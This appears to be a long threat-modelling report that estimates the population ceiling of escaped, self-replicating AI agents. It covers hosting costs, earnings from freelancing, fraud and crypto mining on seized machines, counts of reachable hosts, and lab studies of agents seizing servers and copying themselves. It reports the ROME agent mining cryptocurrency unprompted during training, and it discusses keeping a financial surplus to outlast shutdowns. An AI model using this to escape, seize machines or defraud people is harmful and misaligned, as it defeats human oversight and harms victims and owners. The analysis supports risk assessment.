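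Qwen3.6-27B is well within Epoch AI's limit. At 4-bit precision, it would leave 18.5 GB of memory free on an RTX 5090, enough for one task of 100,000 tokens. Sarı gives a median rent for the card of $0.72 an hour, or about $6,300 a year. But Air and colleagues ran the model on an A100 and only inferred that a consumer card would be enough. Compressing the model to 4-bit precision might also make it worse at the long tasks an escaped agent would need to complete.

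Precision also affects the choice of hardware for larger models. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters. According to NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, the 8-bit version runs on one server with eight H200s, while a 4-bit version can use H100s or A100s. Moving from eight H200s to eight 80 GB A100s would cut the yearly cost from $323,000 to about $136,000 at the November median prices.

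The largest open-weight models don't fit on one such server at either precision. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*. Its weights would need three servers with eight H200s each at 8-bit precision, costing about $969,000 a year, or two of those servers at 4-bit precision, costing about $646,000. Moonshot has since released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) describes as the world's largest open-source model.

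### One server, many copies

A GPU generating text for a single copy spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory, while its processors are largely idle. Batching uses that idle capacity by reading the weights once and using them to compute the next token for many copies at the same time.

An A100 can read about 2,000 GB of memory per second. Reading the 54 GB of Qwen3.6-27B's weights therefore takes 27 milliseconds, which limits a single copy to about 37 tokens a second. If ten copies fill the remaining 26 GB with their working memory, each step reads 80 GB and takes 40 milliseconds, so each copy produces up to 25 tokens a second. Together they produce up to 250 tokens a second, nearly seven times as much as a single copy for the same rent.

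A mixture-of-experts model gains less from batching while the batch is small, because different copies need different experts. One token uses about 2% of the experts in a MiMo-V2.5-Pro layer. If 100 copies each used a random set of experts, the GPUs would read about 88% of the layer's experts at every step.

Working memory usually limits the number of copies. In *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a deployment guide from the cloud company Vultr, the model runs on eight B200s with 192 GB of memory each. The guide's settings let the software use 90% of this memory, which leaves about 700 GB once the weights are loaded at 8-bit precision. At Sarı's November median of $7.99 per B200-hour, the server costs about $560,000 a year.

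| Text each copy holds | Copies that fit | Yearly cost per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 tokens (the model's maximum) | 27 | $20,700 |
| 100,000 tokens | 70 | $8,000 |
| 10,000 tokens | 700 | $800 |

Vultr's settings also cap the server at 1,024 simultaneous requests, a limit set in the software configuration rather than a measurement of what the server can handle. The server could reach that cap only if copies held fewer than about 7,000 tokens each on average, which is very little for an agent on a long job. For such agents, 27 to 70 copies is the more useful part of the range.

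Even that range comes from memory arithmetic, not a throughput test. Agents typically read far more text than they write, and processing long inputs takes a lot of computing, so each copy could become very slow before the memory is full. But a copy that is waiting for a website or a program needs no processor time, and software can move its working memory off the GPU until it resumes. Throughput measured at the expected task length would give a better estimate. GPU rents are also uncertain. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour on 28 November, which would raise every cost in the table by about a fifth.

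Some published counts of agents are counts of servers, and others are counts of copies. Air and colleagues count a replica when a newly installed server answers requests, so their unit is the server. The roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July evaluation were copies, and the number of servers they used isn't clear from that count alone. If each copy needed a server like Vultr's, 1,200 copies would cost $672 million a year. At 70 copies per server, they would need 18 servers, which would cost about $10 million a year.

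Batching also makes costs rise in steps. The first copy on a rented host costs as much as the whole machine, and further copies add no rent until the machine is full. A population that can pay only half the rent therefore can't run any copies on that host. Shutting down a host removes every copy on it, so an analyst who takes a removal rate from reports of seized or cancelled servers should apply that rate to hosts rather than to individual copies.

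A copy can buy inference from a company that shares its servers among many customers, instead of paying for a whole machine. Qu and colleagues cite a cost of about $1 an hour to run MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, under certain configurations. That is $8,760 a year for a copy that runs continuously, close to the $8,000 for one-seventieth of Vultr's server.

### Small cheap copies or large capable ones

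At the November medians, a host for MiMo-V2.5-Pro costs 19 times as much as one for Qwen3.6-27B. The difference per copy is smaller. If each copy needs 10 GB of working memory, the A100 has room for two copies of Qwen3.6-27B at $8,500 a year each, or five at 8-bit precision for $3,400 each. The spare 100 GB on the eight H200s has room for ten copies of MiMo-V2.5-Pro, at $32,000 a year each. The large model therefore costs about four to ten times as much per copy, provided that the agents can fill the server.

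A cheaper copy may also earn less, because customers pay for finished work and errors accumulate over a long job. Suppose a small model gets each step right 95% of the time and a large one 99%, and a single mistake ruins the job. Over 20 steps, the small model finishes 36% of jobs and the large one 82%. If the large model costs four times as much to run and both take the same time per job, the small one is cheaper per finished job. Over 50 steps, the success rates fall to 8% and 61%, so the large model is cheaper.

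Size is only a rough guide to capability. In Air and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-27B replicated more often than the larger but older Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The smaller model also uses more parameters for each token, 27 billion compared with 10 billion. Analysts should therefore compare models by their results on the kind of work the agents would do.

Seized machines carry no rent, so a small model is no longer cheaper to run, but it can still run on more machines. Qwen3.6-27B needs one 80 GB GPU at 16-bit precision, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro at 8-bit needs a server with more than a terabyte of GPU memory.

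## Estimating how much money escaped agents could earn

Calculating the money ceiling, K = Y/c, requires an estimate of Y, the agents' total daily income after every expense except running the copies. An analyst can work bottom-up, by measuring what one agent earns in a test, subtracting its costs and scaling up, but the test conditions are artificial. An analyst can also work top-down, by taking the size of a market and assuming that agents capture some share of it, but nobody has measured that share.

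### What agents earn from freelance work

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI created the *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of 240 freelance projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). Most of the projects came from freelancers on the platform Upwork, and they include 3D modelling, architecture, audio editing and data analysis. Each project contains the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. An agent receives the brief and the files, and three human evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept its work. The projects took the professionals 28.9 hours on average. The average price was $632.60, and the median was $200.

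When the benchmark was released in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Mazeika and colleagues also added up "dollars earned", counting each accepted project at the price the human had charged. Manus earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. That is only 1.2% of the money, because the jobs it completed were mostly cheap. The completion rates of the six agents tested imply 25 successes in total, worth an average of about $231 each.

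Scores have risen quickly since then. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported a top score of 16.1% in July. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* both put it at 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Fable 5. Developers have released stronger models since July, so the best score today may be higher.

Multiplying a completion rate by a price gives the expected income from one attempt. The table shows this income at two prices: the average for all projects and the $231 that the successful ones fetched in 2025. The last column shows the most that the testers let each agent spend on a project.

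| Agent | Projects completed | Income per attempt at $632.60 | Income per attempt at $231 | Spending limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | $16 | $6 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $14 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $19 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $37 | $150 |

An agent that always spent up to its limit would lose money in every case except Opus 4.8 at the higher price, which would make a $3 profit per attempt. Actual spending was lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the limits high enough that most projects would finish below them. Fable 5 would break even spending $100 per attempt if its jobs paid the average price, and $37 if they paid as much as the successful jobs of 2025.

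It isn't clear which price is more accurate. The Center for AI Safety found that the newer models did not fail more often on projects that had taken humans longer. Since longer projects usually pay more, this finding favours the higher price. The lower price is based on only 25 successes by older agents.

An escaped agent running its own model would pay rent for a server instead of buying tokens from a developer. In the previous section's arithmetic, one copy of MiMo-V2.5-Pro on a full server cost $32,000 a year, or about $88 a day. If it matched Fable 5's completion rate, attempted one project a day and received the average price, it would make a profit of $12 a day. At $231 per job, it would lose about $51 a day. No published result shows that it can match Fable 5's completion rate.

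These figures also don't account for the difficulty of finding work. The freelancers who supplied the projects had, on average, completed 89 earlier jobs and earned $23,364 on Upwork, while a new seller has no record to show clients. The benchmark also leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this and two other benchmarks are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score wouldn't imply full automation of the job. An escaped agent would also have trouble getting paid. Xu (2026) notes in *The Agent Economy* that an agent has no legal identity of its own with which to open a bank account.

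An agent that failed would also lose future work. Fable 5 fell short on 84% of projects, and few clients would rehire a seller with that record. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom and submitted it with a malformed 3D model. A client who opened the 3D model would probably ask for a refund.

An escaped agent would have the advantage of choosing its jobs, whereas the benchmark scores every project. In 2025, agents succeeded mainly at audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts. If an agent could identify $200 jobs that it completes half the time, it would earn $100 per attempt on average. This would match Fable 5's average at the higher price, and might take much less computing.

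But agents are poor judges of finished work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. An income estimate based on AI-graded results could therefore be nearly three times too high.

### Agents that held their own money

Qu and colleagues point out that no comprehensive benchmark measures both an agent's revenue and its running costs. They cite one agent that wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and took in about $200 in a week, or roughly ten cents a post. They also quote a cost of a dollar an hour for running MiniMax M2.5. At that rate, a week of continuous operation would cost $168 and leave about $32. This calculation combines two unrelated cases, because they don't give the blogging agent's own costs. Another 2,000 posts might not bring in another $200, since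 they would compete for the same readers.

Spore.fun ran for longer and involved much more money. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, a seller of computing power, launched this public experiment on 25 December 2024. Each agent has a cryptocurrency wallet and an account on the social network X. When it is created, it issues its own meme coin, a token with little use beyond speculation, and it pays for its computing with the money that buyers put in. If the token's total value reaches $500,000, the agent may create offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token doesn't reach that value within a set period, for example 14 days, the agent is programmed to shut itself down.

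Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, followed the agents from January to April 2025 using their posts, blockchain records and interviews with two developers. The first agent had two offspring, Adam and Eve. The next three generations had six, four and one members. By 18 May, all 13 descendants were gone, but the original agent survived with $114,072 in its wallet.

Dividing the size of each generation by that of the one before gives a rough reproduction number. It was 2 for the first agent, 3 for its offspring, then 0.67, 0.25 and finally zero. Escaped agents might fare differently, because the designers chose the $500,000 rule and the programmed shutdowns. The developers also kept a kill switch, so none of these agents had escaped. Still, this case shows that a population able to double and triple can disappear within five months once it loses its source of money.

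The money in the wallet would pay for one copy at $50 a day for more than six years. But it is weak evidence of what such agents earn on average, because the wallet belongs to the only survivor of 14. The balance also doesn't show the agent's profit, and Hu and Rong don't publish the income and costs needed to calculate it. The agent's token had a market value of $1.1 million, but much of that couldn't have been cashed out, because heavy selling would have driven down the price.

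Most of the money came from people who hoped to resell the tokens at a higher price. One developer recalled that the market was "so hot" that Adam's and Eve's tokens attracted large sums almost at once. But trading bots bought up new agents' tokens at launch and left little for the agents themselves, so the developers had to rewrite the launch process twice to keep the experiment going. An agent without developers to help it would have had to solve that problem alone.

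Hu and Rong report that another agent, Terminal of Truths, asked for and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. That would pay for one copy at $50 a day for 1,000 days, but the payment depended on the novelty of an AI asking for money. An analyst should therefore count it as a one-off payment and not as the daily income of a typical copy.

Running out of money may not remove an agent for good. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, describes agents on blockchain systems as freezing when they can't pay and resuming when anyone tops up their wallet. They can resume only if somebody keeps storing their data in the meantime. Where the data is kept, a fall in income reduces the number of running copies, but the frozen copies could restart when income recovers.

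### Taking a share of a market

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports of online crime, mostly from Americans. It published its 2025 figures on 6 April 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*). Reported losses were $20.877 billion, of which more than $11.366 billion involved cryptocurrency (FOX 7 Austin, *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report as Americans lose billions*, 2026). Online fraud accounted for about 453,000 complaints and more than $17.7 billion of the total losses (HSToday, *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*).

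The FBI also included a section on scams involving AI for the first time. Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints and almost $893 million in losses. As far as anyone knows, people ran these scams using AI tools, so the total doesn't measure what escaped agents earn. It also leaves out cases in which the victim never noticed the AI.

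Many victims of online crime don't report it. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, puts actual losses in 2025 at $148.2 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group estimates $80.7 billion for crimes involving cryptocurrency and $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud. All three figures are about 7.1 times the FBI's, which suggests that the group used a single multiplier. If so, its estimates don't show whether victims of AI scams report more or less often than other victims.

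The table applies three shares to four possible markets. The shares are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range, and no evidence supports one over another.

| Market (losses in 2025) | 0.1% a year | 1% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related complaints to the FBI ($893 million) | $0.9 million | $8.9 million | $89 million |
| Cryptocurrency-related complaints ($11.4 billion) | $11 million | $114 million | $1.1 billion |
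| All complaints ($20.9 billion) | $21 million | $209 million | $2.1 billion |
| Estimated actual losses ($148.2 billion) | $148 million | $1.5 billion | $14.8 billion |

The largest estimate is more than 16,000 times the smallest. The assumed market share accounts for a factor of 100, and the choice of market for a factor of 166. Two analysts who both assume "1% of online crime" could therefore differ more than two who use the same market but different shares.

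The AI-related complaints provide a check on the higher shares. To account for a tenth of all reported losses, escaped agents would have to take $2.1 billion, more than twice what victims lost in 2025 in all the complaints that the FBI linked to AI. A share of 0.1% would be about 2% of those AI-related losses, which is much easier to imagine.

Escaped agents would probably hold cryptocurrency, so an analyst could estimate their earnings as a percentage of illicit cryptocurrency flows. Estimates of these flows add up what arrives at blockchain addresses linked to crime. The totals can include trade with sanctioned organisations, which an agent could hardly take a share of, and money that moves through several addresses may be counted more than once. An analyst should remove this trade and any double counting before applying a percentage.

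Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold funds and pay them out automatically. If AI systems can find flaws in these contracts, thieves can take the money at risk only once, and owners can protect it by fixing or emptying the contract. Therefore, only the value of newly exposed contracts each year counts as continuing income.

### From victims' losses to money an agent can spend

Victims lose more than criminals gain. A reported loss can include the cost of repairing systems or of interrupted work, none of which goes to the thief. Banks sometimes reverse a payment before anyone withdraws the money. Thieves usually sell stolen goods or data for less than they were worth to the owner.

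Thieves lose more of the money after the theft. Cryptocurrency exchanges and police can freeze funds, and courts can return them to victims. Laundering, which means disguising where money came from, also costs money because those who help charge for the risk. Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the level of the blockchain itself, but Hu and Fangting point out that companies that issue stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of an ordinary currency, can freeze them even when nobody can shut down the agent that holds them.

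Suppose that of every $100 in reported losses, $80 reaches accounts the thieves control. Banks and exchanges then freeze or recover a quarter of it, which leaves $60, and laundering costs a fifth of that, which leaves $48. If the fraud cost $18 to carry out, including failed attempts, $30 remains to pay for computing. These numbers are invented, but they show how several moderate deductions can remove most of the money. If 30% of reported losses remained, a 1% share of the losses in all complaints would provide $63 million a year for computing, rather than $209 million.

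Correcting for underreporting raises the estimate. If actual losses are 7.1 times reported losses and agents can spend 30% of what they take, their spendable income is about 2.1 times their share of reported losses. Correcting only for underreporting could make the estimate about three times too high, and correcting only for the fraction agents can spend could make it about seven times too low.

Fraud can pay for far more computing than the freelance results suggest. The average loss in the FBI's AI-related complaints was about $40,000. If an agent kept 30% of one such loss, it would have $12,000, enough to run a copy at $50 a day for eight months. But the average covers only frauds that led to a complaint, and nobody can estimate an expected daily income from it without knowing how many attempts fail for each one that succeeds.

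At $50 a day per copy, each $1 million of spendable income a year pays for about 55 copies. This is true of both legal and illegal income, but illegal income probably also raises the removal rate, because victims complain and investigators trace the payments.

### Mining on diverted machines

Mining cryptocurrency earns money without having to persuade a client or a victim. Miners run calculations that a blockchain requires, and the network pays them in its own currency. *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on the Alibaba-affiliated agent ROME, reports that the agent mined cryptocurrency during its training. The researchers first suspected that a faulty setting or an outside attacker had set off the firewall's alerts. When the alerts kept returning at irregular intervals, they compared the timing with the training records and found that the alerts matched episodes in which the agent was running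 code.

The episode shows that an agent can start turning computing power into money without anyone suggesting it. The researchers' account gives no figure for the currency mined and doesn't describe the agent spending any, so it doesn't show that the agent could have covered its own running costs.

The rental price of GPUs limits how much an agent could earn by diverting them to mine cryptocurrency. If mining paid much more than rent, owners would mine with their GPUs instead of renting them out, so mining income per GPU shouldn't stay far above the rent, which is about $47 a day for an A100. An agent that mined on rented machines would usually lose money, so mining makes sense only on machines that somebody else pays for.

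On a seized machine that could run the model, mining cryptocurrency would at best pay for about one similar rented machine, so the agent might as well run a copy there. Mining is more useful on seized machines that are too small to run the model. If each earned a hypothetical $0.50 a day, 100 of them would pay for one copy that costs $50 a day. An estimate that ignores small machines would miss this income.

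Mining income doesn't grow indefinitely with the number of machines. Many networks pay out a roughly fixed amount per day regardless of the number of miners, so each new miner takes part of its reward from the others. Mining also produces recognizable network traffic, which helped expose the agent in the ROME case.

### Why income per copy falls as numbers rise

Copies of the same model can do the same jobs and would try the same frauds, so they compete with one another. The first copy to offer a cheap logo service takes the easiest clients, leaving later copies with the harder ones. A fraud works less well once banks recognise it and people have warned their relatives, and once one copy has taken a victim's savings, no other copy can steal them. Qu and colleagues also expect profit opportunities to decay over time, which they see as one reason an agent would have to keep changing its methods.

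A simple formula captures the effect. Suppose that all copies together could never earn more than M dollars a day, and that h copies would earn half of it. With n copies running, total income is Mn/(n + h), and each copy earns M/(n + h). The population stops growing when that equals the cost c of running a copy, which gives:

K = M/c - h

Let M be $40,000 and h be 400, both invented values. A single copy then earns about $100 a day. With 100 copies, each earns $80 a day, and with 400, each earns $50. If a copy costs $50 a day, the ceiling is 400 copies, which together earn the $20,000 a day that earlier examples assumed.

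The table compares three ways of treating income, assuming that 2,000 rentable hosts are available with room for one copy each.

| Cost of one copy per day | Ceiling if every copy earns $100 | Ceiling if total income is $20,000 | Ceiling if copies compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 |
| $50 | 2,000 | 400 | 400 |
| $80 | 2,000 | 250 | 100 |

If each copy's earnings stay constant, any cost per copy below $100 lets the population grow until hosts run out. Competition lowers that ceiling by 40% when each copy costs $25 and by 95% when each costs $80. Cutting the cost from $50 to $25 would double the number of copies that a fixed income could support, but under competition it triples the ceiling, because copies can then profitably take jobs that paid too little before.

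The formula connects the two methods. A bottom-up measurement of what one copy earns with little competition gives M/h, and a top-down estimate of the money that agents could take from a market, after deductions, gives M. Dividing M by that copy's income gives h. A common mistake is to multiply one agent's measured income by the number of copies. In this example, that would give $40,000 a day for 400 copies, which is twice the true figure, and the result for 1,600 copies would be five times too high.

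Escaped agents would compete with each other and with anyone else running the same open-weight model. A client who knows that the model can do a job has little reason to pay an escaped agent much more than the job costs to run. Mazeika and colleagues measure this effect as "autoflation", the percentage by which AI lowers the total cost of the benchmark's projects. They count each project at the human's price or the cost of the cheapest AI agent that succeeded, whichever is lower. In 2025 the reduction was close to zero, because agents completed so few projects. As completion rates rise, agents can do more jobs, but the price of those jobs should fall.

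The measure leaves out the cost of failed attempts, which an agent running a business would have to pay. If each attempt costs $20 and one in five succeeds, a finished job costs $100 on average, so an agent that charged only $20 per job would lose money. Prices for work that AI often gets wrong may therefore stay well above the cost of one attempt, and such work could remain profitable for longer.

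A population that spread across several markets would saturate each one more slowly. Two separate markets like the one above would support 800 copies at $50 a day if agents were equally good at both.

Whether copies share their earnings also affects how many run. If each copy keeps running as long as it covers its own cost, the population grows to 400 and no copy has money left over. A coordinated group that wanted the largest surplus would stop at about 166 copies and have roughly $3,400 a day left over. It could save that money to replace copies that defenders shut down, so a smaller population might be harder to remove than one at its maximum size.

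## Counting the machines that could host a copy

Besides money, the number of copies depends on N, the number of hosts that agents could obtain. An analyst can estimate N by starting with the world's stock of suitable chips and excluding machines that have too little graphics memory, that agents can't reach, that they can't rent or break into, or that they would lose too soon for a copy to matter.

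### The world's stock of suitable chips

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs over the four financial years to January 2026. Nvidia doesn't publish the number, so they base the estimate on its data-centre revenue, about $472 billion over that period, and the price of its recent GPUs, roughly $25,000 to $40,000 each.

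Dividing the revenue by those prices actually gives 12 to 19 million. The true figure could be lower, because the revenue includes networking equipment, or higher, because older and smaller GPUs sold for less. The estimate also leaves out chips sold since January 2026 and chips from other makers, such as AMD and Google. An error of this size hardly matters for N, because the later filters are far more uncertain.

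Most of these GPUs have at least 80 GB of memory, according to Guan and colleagues, enough to run a model like Qwen3.6-27B. Larger models need several GPUs in the same machine. If 15 million GPUs all had enough memory, they could form 15 million hosts for Qwen3.6-27B, 7.5 million for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which needs two GPUs, and fewer than 1.9 million for MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which needs eight. An analyst should therefore use the same model to estimate N and the cost per copy.

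Data-centre servers often hold eight GPUs, so one break-in could provide room for eight copies of a small model, and one clean-up would remove all eight. A company may also run thousands of servers under a few administrator accounts. Agents would therefore tend to gain and lose hosts in batches, and an estimate that treats each GPU as a separate target will understate how much the population would fluctuate.

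Home computers could also host copies, but few have enough graphics memory. At 4-bit precision, Qwen3.6-27B needs about 23.5 GB for its weights and one task of 100,000 tokens, so it would barely fit on a 24 GB gaming card. Surveys of gamers' hardware overstate how common such cards are among all PCs, because gamers buy better cards than most people. Owners also turn their computers off, and a PC that is on for six hours a day supports a quarter of a copy on average. The owner may also notice that games run slowly.

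### From chips to hosts that agents could obtain

Most of the world's GPUs are behind firewalls in private networks. Air and colleagues write that few internet-facing servers have suitable GPUs today, and that finding GPU servers that are both reachable and exploitable is probably the main bottleneck for self-replication outside the laboratory. They didn't test this, because they gave their agents the address of each target.

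Internet scans can help estimate how many servers agents could reach. A scan can count the servers that respond as inference servers, which are promising hosts because they already run a model. But the responses may not show how much memory a server has or whether it uses a GPU, and the scan may count a server twice if its address changes. The scan also misses machines that agents could reach only from inside a company's network. A seized office PC can't run the model, but it may give agents access to a GPU server that can. The number of reachable hosts can therefore grow as agents spread.

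Rentable machines are easy to find, but they may already be in use. Price listings are a poor guide to how many are free, since one listing may cover a single server or thousands, and several resellers may list the same machine. Sarı found that 30% of H100 listings had confirmed availability on 5 November, but the share of rentable H100s that were idle could have been higher or lower. Agents could also outbid other customers, so the supply depends partly on how much the agents can pay.

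For machines that agents would have to seize, the analyst needs to know what share of reachable GPU servers have a weakness the agents can exploit. The share among computers in general could be misleading in either direction. An owner who leaves a GPU server open to the internet by mistake has probably made other mistakes, while large data centres employ people to prevent such mistakes.

The last filter makes it easy to count the same removals twice, because the formula K = N(1 - 1/R0) already accounts for defenders who find and shut down copies. N should therefore exclude only machines where a copy would be shut down before it could do anything useful, such as setting up another copy.

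Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant, which found that companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. If the removal rate is constant, defenders find about 7% of the remaining intruders each day. But most intruders don't keep expensive GPUs busy around the clock, as an agent might. An owner who needs the GPUs for other work might notice an agent within hours, while an owner who had left them idle might not notice until the electricity bill arrived. Air and colleagues also list large file transfers, unusual GPU use and new inference programs as signs that defenders could look for.

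The table applies the filters to seized hosts for a model that needs one 80 GB GPU. The first two rows use published figures, and the other percentages are invented to show how the calculation works.

| Filter | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre GPUs shipped | 12 million | 15 million | 20 million |
| Share with enough memory | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Share of those that agents can reach | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
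| Share of those they can break into | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Share of those they can keep long enough | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| **Hosts** | **12** | **2,250** | **288,000** |

The high estimate is 24,000 times the low one. The first two rows account for a factor of three and the last three filters for a factor of 8,000. Better data on chip sales would therefore narrow the estimate only a little, while a survey of a few thousand exposed GPU servers, with their owners' permission, could narrow it a lot.

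### Stolen accounts and keys

A stolen cloud account provides a host only if it can start GPU servers. Cloud companies often cap the number of GPUs an account can start, and for many customers the cap is low or zero. An account that can't start GPU servers provides only ordinary servers, which could be used as dependent machines.

An API key is a code that lets a program use a model on the seller's servers. Someone who steals a key can normally use only the models the seller offers and cannot upload other weights. Guan and colleagues kept stolen keys and cloud accounts out of their experiment to show that their agents could spread without them. They expect that future agents could use both to depend less on the GPUs in the networks they enter.

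In a population estimate, a stolen key is more like stolen money than a host. Qu and colleagues quote a dollar an hour for MiniMax M2.5, so a key with $2,400 left under its spending limit would pay to run one copy for 100 days. The analyst should add the key's value to the agents' income and leave N unchanged.

### What mining botnets suggest

Criminals already take over machines for their computing power. A botnet is a group of hijacked computers under one operator's control, and some botnets mine cryptocurrency. In early 2018, the security company Proofpoint counted more than 526,000 infected Windows machines in one such botnet, Smominru, and estimated that it earned about $8,500 a day.

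If one in a thousand of the botnet's 526,000 machines had a GPU that could run a capable model, the botnet would contain 526 hosts. Its income was 1.6 cents per machine a day. At $50 a day per copy, its total income would pay for 170 rented copies, or one for every 3,100 machines. The previous section's example assumed 50 cents a day per machine, which seems high by comparison, although hardware and cryptocurrency prices have changed since 2018.

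Traditional worms have spread just as widely. Guan and colleagues note that WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017, but few of those would have had powerful GPUs. Analysts using such figures should also check whether they count machines infected at one time or all those infected over several months. The second count is higher because owners clean some machines while others are still getting infected.

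Escaped agents could break into machines by some of the same routes criminals use today. Guan and colleagues built their test network partly from weaknesses that cryptocurrency-mining gangs had exploited in real attacks, including the Kinsing and TeamTNT campaigns. The size of those campaigns would indicate how many machines were open to attack, but an analyst would still need to know what share had suitable GPUs.

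### How often agents copied themselves in laboratories

The number of hosts also depends on whether agents can turn a vulnerable machine into a working host. Three groups have tested this under increasingly difficult conditions, but none of the tests came close to the conditions an escaped agent would face.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave each agent login details for a service that assigned it a simulated machine with one 80 GB GPU, so the agents didn't have to break in. They told each agent to copy itself there but not how. A trial counted as a success if the new copy's model and agent program both ran and answered requests. Of 32 systems, each built around a different model, 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two, based on Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411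 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each succeeded seven times. With so few trials, the true success rate for either could plausibly be between about 40% and 89%.

Some small models also succeeded. Pan and colleagues report a 30% success rate for Qwen2.5-14B and elsewhere give 10% for a model of 14 billion parameters. The second figure may be for Phi-4, a model of about the same size that they also tested. They point out that a model this small can run on a personal computer, but the copies in the experiment ran on a data-centre GPU, so the results don't show how often an agent could install itself on an ordinary PC.

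Pan and colleagues also observed successful runs on machines with missing software, restricted networks or too little disk space, so the fact that a machine isn't ready to run a model is not enough reason to exclude it from N. Fudan University's *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, the project's web page, describes a chain in which a copy receives instructions to copy itself again, but gives no success rate.

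In October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rated the Fudan study "weakly plausible" evidence that AI systems can replicate autonomously. The review found that neither this study nor a 2025 benchmark of separate replication tasks showed an agent that kept replicating without help while it acquired resources and avoided detection. That seems fair, because Pan and colleagues supplied the machine and the login details, so their study did not test whether an agent could get past the filters for reach and access.

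In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told agents to take over a server that ran a web application and install a working model on it. Each application had one planted flaw that was easy to exploit, and the servers had no defences. The instructions named the target but not the flaw. The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, while the Qwen models installed copies of themselves.

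| Model in control | Runs, excluding refusals | Took control of the server | Got a copy working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |

GPT-5.4 also succeeded in 33% of runs, or 12 of 36, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never did.

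Opus 4 already took control of the server in every run, so the whole rise from 6% to 81% on this target came from moving the weights and getting the model to run. The Decoder reports that the researchers link the rise to progress in both hacking and coding, but the target was too easy to show whether newer Claude models are better at breaking in. The results suggest that setting up a model on a seized server has become much less of an obstacle, but they are little help in estimating how many real servers an agent could seize.

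Air and colleagues exclude refusals from these rates, which makes a large difference for some models. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs against the first target, and counting those refusals, it produced a working copy in only 7% of attempts. The rate without refusals is more useful for estimating how fast an already spreading population could grow, because an agent that refuses to copy itself wouldn't be part of that population. The rate that includes refusals is relevant to whether a given model would start to spread at all.

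The copies could also make further copies. When Air and colleagues started Qwen3.5-122B-A10B from machines that earlier copies had set up, it succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third. The targets had different flaws, so the fall from 19% doesn't prove that copies became less capable. In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help. The researchers had rented and prepared all four servers, so the run shows that agents can easily cross borders and providers once they have a target, but not how long they would take to find one.

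### Reasoning hosts and dependent machines

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, built a worm whose copies used an open-weight model to plan each attack, and released it into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. In 15 seven-day runs, it gained full control of 23.1 machines on average and started a working agent on 20.4 of them. The paper gives the first figure as 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% matches the share of correctly identified weaknesses (31.3 on average) that led to full control.

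Most of those 20.4 machines depended on other machines to run the model. Only five of the 33 represented computers with GPUs, and agents on those were designed to run the model and do the reasoning for agents on the rest. An agent on an ordinary office computer could scan the network and attack neighbouring machines, but it had to send every request for reasoning to a machine with a GPU.

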